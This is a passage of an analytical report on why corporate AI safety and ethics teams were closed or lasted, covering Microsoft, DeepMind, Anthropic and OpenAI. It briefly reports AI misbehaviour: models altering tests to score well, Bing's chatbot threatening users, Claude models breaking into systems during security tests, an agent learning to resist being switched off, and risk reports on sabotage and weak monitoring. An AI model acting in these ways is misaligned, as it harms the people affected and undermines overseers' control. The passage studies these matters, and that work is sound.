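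But most of these teams did not exist in 2016, so companies could not have closed them then. If the count begins in September 2022, with the first dissolution on the list, the twelve-month windows cover 26 of the remaining 51 months, and 4.1 of the eight dissolutions would be expected to fall inside them by chance. The actual number is four. This fairer comparison shows no visible connection between closures and attention in either direction.

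Platformer reported the end of Mission Alignment some weeks after it happened, and other closures may also have been reported late. Dating all eight dissolutions a month earlier does not change the totals, which remain two within six months and four within twelve.

Unreported closures are a more serious problem. DeepMind's Ethics & Society, for example, disappeared without an announcement or a known date. Reporters are more likely to look into a small team's fate when readers care about AI, so the list probably misses more closures from quiet periods than from busy ones. Those missing closures would support the view that teams are for show, so the lack of any recorded dissolution in the second year after a peak is weaker evidence against that view than it appears.

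Changes to safety teams also attract public attention, which makes it harder to tell whether they follow it. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) classified 3,661 news articles on AI ethics from August 2018 to August 2019, and 11 percent of them concerned the ethics advisory groups of large technology companies. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranked Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru as the second most covered story on AI ethics in 2020, with 3.5 percent of the total, although it happened only in December. None of the four peaks is a change to a team, which limits the problem, but a company's treatment of its safety staff can still account for a large part of public attention.

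Companies also draw public attention to AI risk deliberately. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that large AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks, whereas tobacco companies spread doubt about present ones. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* offers some evidence that companies help set the terms of this debate. It found that mentions of "safe" and "safety" on OpenAI's website peaked in 2023 and 2024, at nearly 700 in a year, while "ethics" stayed rare. Public alarm and new safety teams may therefore share a cause, as with OpenAI in 2023.

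There is also no list of what happened to other teams at these companies. Technology companies move and close teams of every kind. If an ordinary engineering team lasts about three years before the company moves or closes it, most of the moves and closures in the table need no special explanation.

### Other explanations for the dates

Layoffs explain the closures of responsible-AI teams fairly well. Twitter and Microsoft each eliminated a team during company-wide cuts, and Meta closed Responsible Innovation during a hiring freeze. Layoffs also explain why these closures clustered between September 2022 and March 2023, when companies across the technology industry were shrinking. They don't explain any of the four team dissolutions at OpenAI, because the company was growing throughout.

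The timing of OpenAI's team changes fits leaders' departures better than it fits public attention. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended within days of the announcement that their leaders were leaving. If Preparedness stopped being a separate team, it did so in the same month that the head of safety systems left. A departure also came shortly before or alongside four of the seven relocations: Google's in 2021, in January 2024 and in September 2026, and OpenAI's in July 2026. Public attention does not match the timing of any kind of closure or relocation this closely. The match may overstate how much leaders matter, because Leike resigned partly over how OpenAI was already treating his team.

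Competition is the only cause supported by a recorded admission, which a Microsoft vice president made in October 2022. But the race to release models has been intense in every month since late 2022, so competition can explain why companies were generally willing to break up teams, but not the timing of Meta's move in November 2023 or OpenAI's in May 2024.

OpenAI's corporate plans come closer to explaining its two most recent dissolutions, one soon after its restructuring and the other during preparations for a share sale. But a coming share sale could lead a company either to dissolve a safety team or to keep it. Investors want fewer distractions from the main product, but they also dislike scandals, and a safety team makes a company look careful at little expense. Neither plan applies to any other company on the list.

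New law explains foundings better than it explains other team changes, but it explains only some of them. The best example is Preparedness, although the official pressure on OpenAI came from the Bletchley summit, not a statute. No founding in the table is later than September 2024, even though American states passed 150 laws mentioning AI in 2025, compared with fewer than ten in 2020, according to Stanford HAI. If laws themselves led companies to found teams, there should have been many foundings in 2025.

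The number of people working on AI governance and the number of businesses with policies grew instead. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* reports that jobs in AI governance increased by 17 percent in 2025, and that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent. Sixty percent of the organisations surveyed said the EU's data protection law had influenced what they did. The figures cover businesses in general, most of which do not train frontier models, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. They do show that companies can put more people on the work while the list of named teams stays the same.

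## Why some teams lasted

As far as outsiders can tell, three groups of safety staff were still at work in late 2026, after most of the others had been closed or broken up. DeepMind's technical safety group dates from about 2016, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI from 2019, and Anthropic's safety teams from the company's founding in 2021.

### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft began with an advisory committee called Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), which Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, set up in 2017. The Cambridge Analytica scandal cannot have prompted them, because it broke the following year. In April 2018 Eric Horvitz, who helped to lead Aether, said that Microsoft had given up significant sales on the committee's advice. He did not name the customers, but Aether probably had real influence if Microsoft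 gave up sales because of it.

Aether's members had other jobs and could only advise. In 2019 Microsoft added a permanent office under Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, to write compulsory rules and oversee how teams applied them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) dates the first version of those rules, the Responsible AI Standard, to the same year. When Microsoft updated the Standard in 2022, it also said it would withdraw face-analysis features that claimed to detect a person's emotions, gender or age. It rebuilt the Standard over the year to mid-2026, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. Every model, platform and application must now meet core requirements. Further requirements apply in particular cases, such as AI agents or chatbots that users may become emotionally attached to.

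The office also reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. A product needs this review if foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first would
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public places might if they discouraged people from protesting

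Since 2019 the office has handled more than 1,900 of these cases, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. In the same year nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a more routine review, in which employees answer a few factual questions and software assigns the relevant requirements. In 2024 the reviews covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

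A count of reviews doesn't show how many of them changed anything. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft said in 2023 it had declined to build or deploy some applications. Outsiders cannot check this without a list of the rejected projects. Microsoft also promised to pause development of any model whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce, in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which collects companies' accounts of how they manage AI risk. As far as outsiders know, it has never had to do so.

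The office has several supporters at the top of the company. A Responsible AI Council meets every quarter under Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, with vice presidents from every area of the business. The office's leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board. Microsoft's 2026 description of this structure does not include Aether, so the compulsory process may have lasted longer than the committee it grew out of.

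Scott did not support every safety team. He was one of the executives whose pressure for faster releases led to the break-up of most of Ethics and Society in October 2022. The Office of Responsible AI survived the same pressure. It was responsible for company-wide rules, and products had to pass its reviews, whereas Ethics and Society offered help that product teams could do without.

### DeepMind's technical safety group

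Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind. The company's technical safety group grew out of that concern and had little to do with products at first. In 2016 one of its researchers and a colleague at Oxford studied how to interrupt a program that learns from rewards. A robot that earns points for moving boxes earns fewer when somebody switches it off, so it may learn to keep people away from the switch. The two researchers showed how to make some learning programs ignore interruptions when they update their behaviour.

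In 2017 the group worked with OpenAI on learning from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The figure learned to do a backflip after about 900 choices. Developers later used the same idea to train chatbots, so work with no obvious customer became commercially valuable. The group kept publishing between 2019 and 2022, when news outlets covered AI's dangers less.

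In early 2024 Google DeepMind put this work into a larger organisation, AI Safety and Alignment, under Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. That August its leaders wrote that the part concerned with AGI had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024, which means it had almost doubled in about twenty months. DeepMind also published a Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the day Bloomberg reported the end of Superalignment. The framework set danger thresholds for models, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did, and gave the safety staff regular tests to run for the rest of the company.

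The group's position became less certain in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time, according to one engineer. A Google spokesperson told her that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. In September, Google moved the 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team to its global affairs division. No news report has said that either change closed the technical safety group, but the group lost colleagues within DeepMind who tested models for some of the same dangers.

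Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, had resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon. According to Nolan, he had argued internally against the deal for months and tried to win over Jeff Dean, then the chief scientist. The safety team's secure place in the company had not given its researchers much say over who could use the models.

### Anthropic's founding and ownership

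Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction and wanted safety to be central to Anthropic, the company they founded in 2021. Safety researchers at other companies have to persuade executives who may have other priorities. Some of Anthropic's founders were safety researchers themselves, so its safety team is an extreme case of a team that depends on the company's leaders.

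Anthropic also used some of its safety research to train its product, Claude. One example is constitutional AI, a method it described in 2022, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles and then trains on the results. If Anthropic had dissolved the team that did this work, it would have had to find other people to do it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Neither arrangement guarantees funding for the safety teams, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers.

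### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its 2026 revision

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and trace parts of the California, New York and European rules to such frameworks. The original policy matched safeguards to levels of capability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon needed filters on its answers, limits on access and stronger protection against theft. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it had to pause.

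Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy includes some of the company's own failures (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before answering, and this omission can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

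Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into those it will keep whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Protection against theft by a foreign state, for example, moved to the second group. In return, the company promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals the company can miss without breaking a commitment, and a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the total risk from its models.

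Anthropic's main argument was that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The company also thought that the old rule gave its staff a bad incentive. Testers who are unsure whether a model has reached a danger threshold have a strong reason to find more doubt in the results if a "yes" would stop the company's most important project for six months. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had spent about a year pushing for it, partly because he felt that some old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts".

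The same incentive can be an argument for the old rule, because a threshold that could stop a project made the testers' findings matter, even if it also made those findings harder to reach. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk across the industry was unacceptable and carry on. Williams and Freund expect such a report to cause far less reaction than a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

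It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up, because a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Partly for that reason, Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They still thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

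Later revisions added some outside oversight. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Amodei defended the February revision in October, saying that the company needed flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which he also argued that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier. This argument gives Anthropic a reason to keep funding safety research but not to let that research slow it down much.

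The February revision changed the consequences of what Anthropic's safety staff might find, but they kept their jobs, so it would not appear in a list of team closures. It closely resembles Peters and Hogwood's example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which changed its approach while keeping its structure.

### Comparing the teams

Strictly speaking, a durable team keeps its task, staff and access through both a change of leader and a fall in public attention. DeepMind's group comes closest. It lost prominent researchers, including Jan Leike, who left for OpenAI in 2021, and went through DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023. Microsoft's office also kept working while public attention was low and after Shum left the company, but Crampton has led it from the start. Anthropic changed the executive responsible for its scaling policy in 2024, replacing one co-founder with another. However,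 it has never been without Amodei, and it was less than two years old when ChatGPT brought public attention back.

The table compares these three with six teams that companies closed, merged or broke up. "Senior backing" means that at least two senior leaders, or one and a board committee, had taken some responsibility for the team's work. "Quiet years" are 2019 to 2022.

| Team | Say over launches | Legal duty | Use to products | Protected budget | Senior backing | Published in quiet years |
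|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | | |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | Compulsory review | Some since 2025 | High | None known | Yes | Some |
| DeepMind technical safety | Advice | Some since 2025 | Low at first | None known | Yes | A lot |
| Anthropic safety teams | Tests under a written policy | Some since 2025 | High | None known | Yes | A lot |
| **Ended as a unit** | | | | | | |
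| Microsoft Ethics and Society | Advice | None | Some | None known | No | Some |
| Google Ethical AI | Advice | None | Some | None known | No | A lot |
| Twitter's ethics team | Advice | None | Some | None known | No | Some |
| Google Responsible Innovation | Review that managers could overrule | None | High | None known | Yes | Some |
| OpenAI Superalignment | None | None | Low | Promised but not delivered | Lost in 2023 | Not yet founded |
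| OpenAI Preparedness (disputed) | Advice | Some since 2025 | High | None known | Yes | Not yet founded |

Support from more than one senior leader best distinguishes the teams that lasted from those that did not. All three lasting teams had it, and four of the six others lacked it or had lost it by the time they ended. The other factors explain less. DeepMind's group lasted without any known power over launches, while Google's Ethical AI team published a great deal but still lost its leaders and its independence. Legal duties are too recent to explain much. A protected budget might help, but this cannot be tested from the cases in the table, because the only team with a public promise of resources never received what OpenAI had promised.

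The exceptions are Responsible Innovation and Preparedness, which their companies split up even though both teams had senior backing and did regular work that product teams needed. At OpenAI, though, the tests continued.

Backing is also easy to misjudge in hindsight, because a team's closure makes its earlier support look weak. In October 2023 Superalignment would have scored well on backing, because one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. A month later he had stopped coming to work. Backing helps only while the people who give it still have power, which is one reason for a team to seek it from several people and a board.

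### Separate and embedded teams

Several of the break-ups moved safety staff out of a central team and into the groups that build products or models. The best argument for this is that safety staff learn about problems while they are still easy to fix. Suppose a researcher working with the people training a model notices in the third week that it gets high marks on programming tasks by altering the tests instead of solving the problems. She can correct the marking that afternoon. A separate team that receives the finished model would see only that it sometimes alters tests, and correcting this may take another training run. The responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often learned about problems late.

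Embedding also makes it harder for a product group to treat safety as somebody else's job. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, could refuse Superalignment's requests for compute without delaying anyone else's work.

The argument for a separate team is that someone must be able to give bad news to the person responsible for the launch. A researcher on the product team who finds a problem that would take a month to fix has to tell a manager who promised to finish the model on time and who also decides her pay. She may do it once, but a company cannot rely on that kind of courage at every launch. A colleague who reports to a different manager risks less by raising the problem. A central team can also notice that three products have the same fault, and it can spend two years on a problem that no current product has.

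These arguments apply to different tasks, because people who find and fix faults need to be near the model, while people who decide whether the fixes are good enough need some distance from its launch. Microsoft roughly follows that division. Its responsible-AI champions work inside the product groups and help them follow the Standard, while the central office writes company policy and handles the sensitive cases. However, the office also helps teams design their products, so it could end up judging its own advice.

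Anthropic has tried something similar with its written risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written by safety staff, argued that the risk of the company's models causing a later catastrophe by acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other employees then reviewed the argument, and METR reviewed it independently. The outside review mattered because the writers and internal reviewers all worked for a company that wanted to release models.

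Embedding staff in product teams does the most damage when a company dissolves its central team at the same time, as Microsoft did with Ethics and Society. Microsoft still had its Office of Responsible AI, but at OpenAI in 2024 no comparable group took over Superalignment's long-term research, although some of the team's members continued similar projects elsewhere.

### What a lasting team can achieve

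A team can last for years without preventing much harm. Microsoft's office was more than three years old when the company added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, users had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened people or declared its love for them, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The company either missed this behaviour in its review or did not consider it a reason to delay the release.

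On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them access to the internet. Anthropic attributed these incidents, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported, partly to poor operational security. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its safety researchers had found the right problems, but this did not prevent the incidents. This resembles the second kind of decoupling, in which staff do their work properly but it makes too little difference to the outcome.

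In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report covering February to July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous chemical and biological requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

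In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July. They reached this view mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

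If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether its developer has an excellent safety team or none. Anthropic's low risk in July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that its safety teams were effective. The main reason for reassurance, the models' limited capability, will disappear as they improve, and the risk will rise unless the safeguards improve as well.

The review has limits of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, although it did neither. METR's other reviews point the same way, however:

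- In 2025 METR (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities.
- Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."
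- In November 2026 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that this risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's teams deserve credit for producing arguments detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. The August report sets out its case as a series of claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists ways those claims could be wrong. A team that existed only for show would be unlikely to publish the weak points in its own argument.

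Some teams continued to influence the industry after they closed. Google dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team, but the model cards the team invented spread across the industry. Microsoft now writes cards for its models and, since January 2026, has published 20 more for its applications and platforms. After Twitter laid off its ethics team, Rumman Chowdhury used her experience with the company's bias bounty to help run a public contest at a hacking conference in August 2023. Thousands of people there looked for flaws in chatbots from several companies. OpenAI still rates its models against the categories and danger levels that its Preparedness team introduced. But a method can lose its value as it spreads, as happened when practitioners ran fairness measures they didn't understand.

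### The bias of studying survivors

The three lasting teams were chosen for this comparison because they lasted, so the features they share may look more important than they are. Suppose forty teams had the support of two executives and only five survived. A study of those five would find that all of them had strong support, but it would leave out the 35 teams that had the same support and failed.

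A fairer method is to start with all the teams that existed at a given time and follow each one. At least eight teams whose later history is known existed in January 2021: two each at Microsoft and Meta, Google's Ethical AI and Responsible Innovation teams, Twitter's ethics team, and DeepMind's technical safety group. By December 2026, only Microsoft's office and DeepMind's group remained recognisable units. Both were among the three teams with clear senior backing. If backing made no difference, both survivors would still come from those three about one time in nine. Backing also gave the strongest result of the six factors compared, so luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests.

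Much of the evidence about the teams that lasted also comes from those teams. Microsoft can publish the number of its reviews every year, but there is no record of what a closed team would have found had it continued. Other teams may have left no public trace, and some of them may have had the same strengths as the teams that lasted.

The teams also faced different dangers. Twitter's team faced a hostile new owner at a company losing millions of dollars a day, while Microsoft remained profitable throughout. Perhaps no ethics team would have survived at Twitter, even if many executives had supported it before the sale. Anthropic's ownership may soon change too, since by late October 2026 it had filed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz noted. Its safety teams have never had to answer to shareholders who invested mainly for growth.
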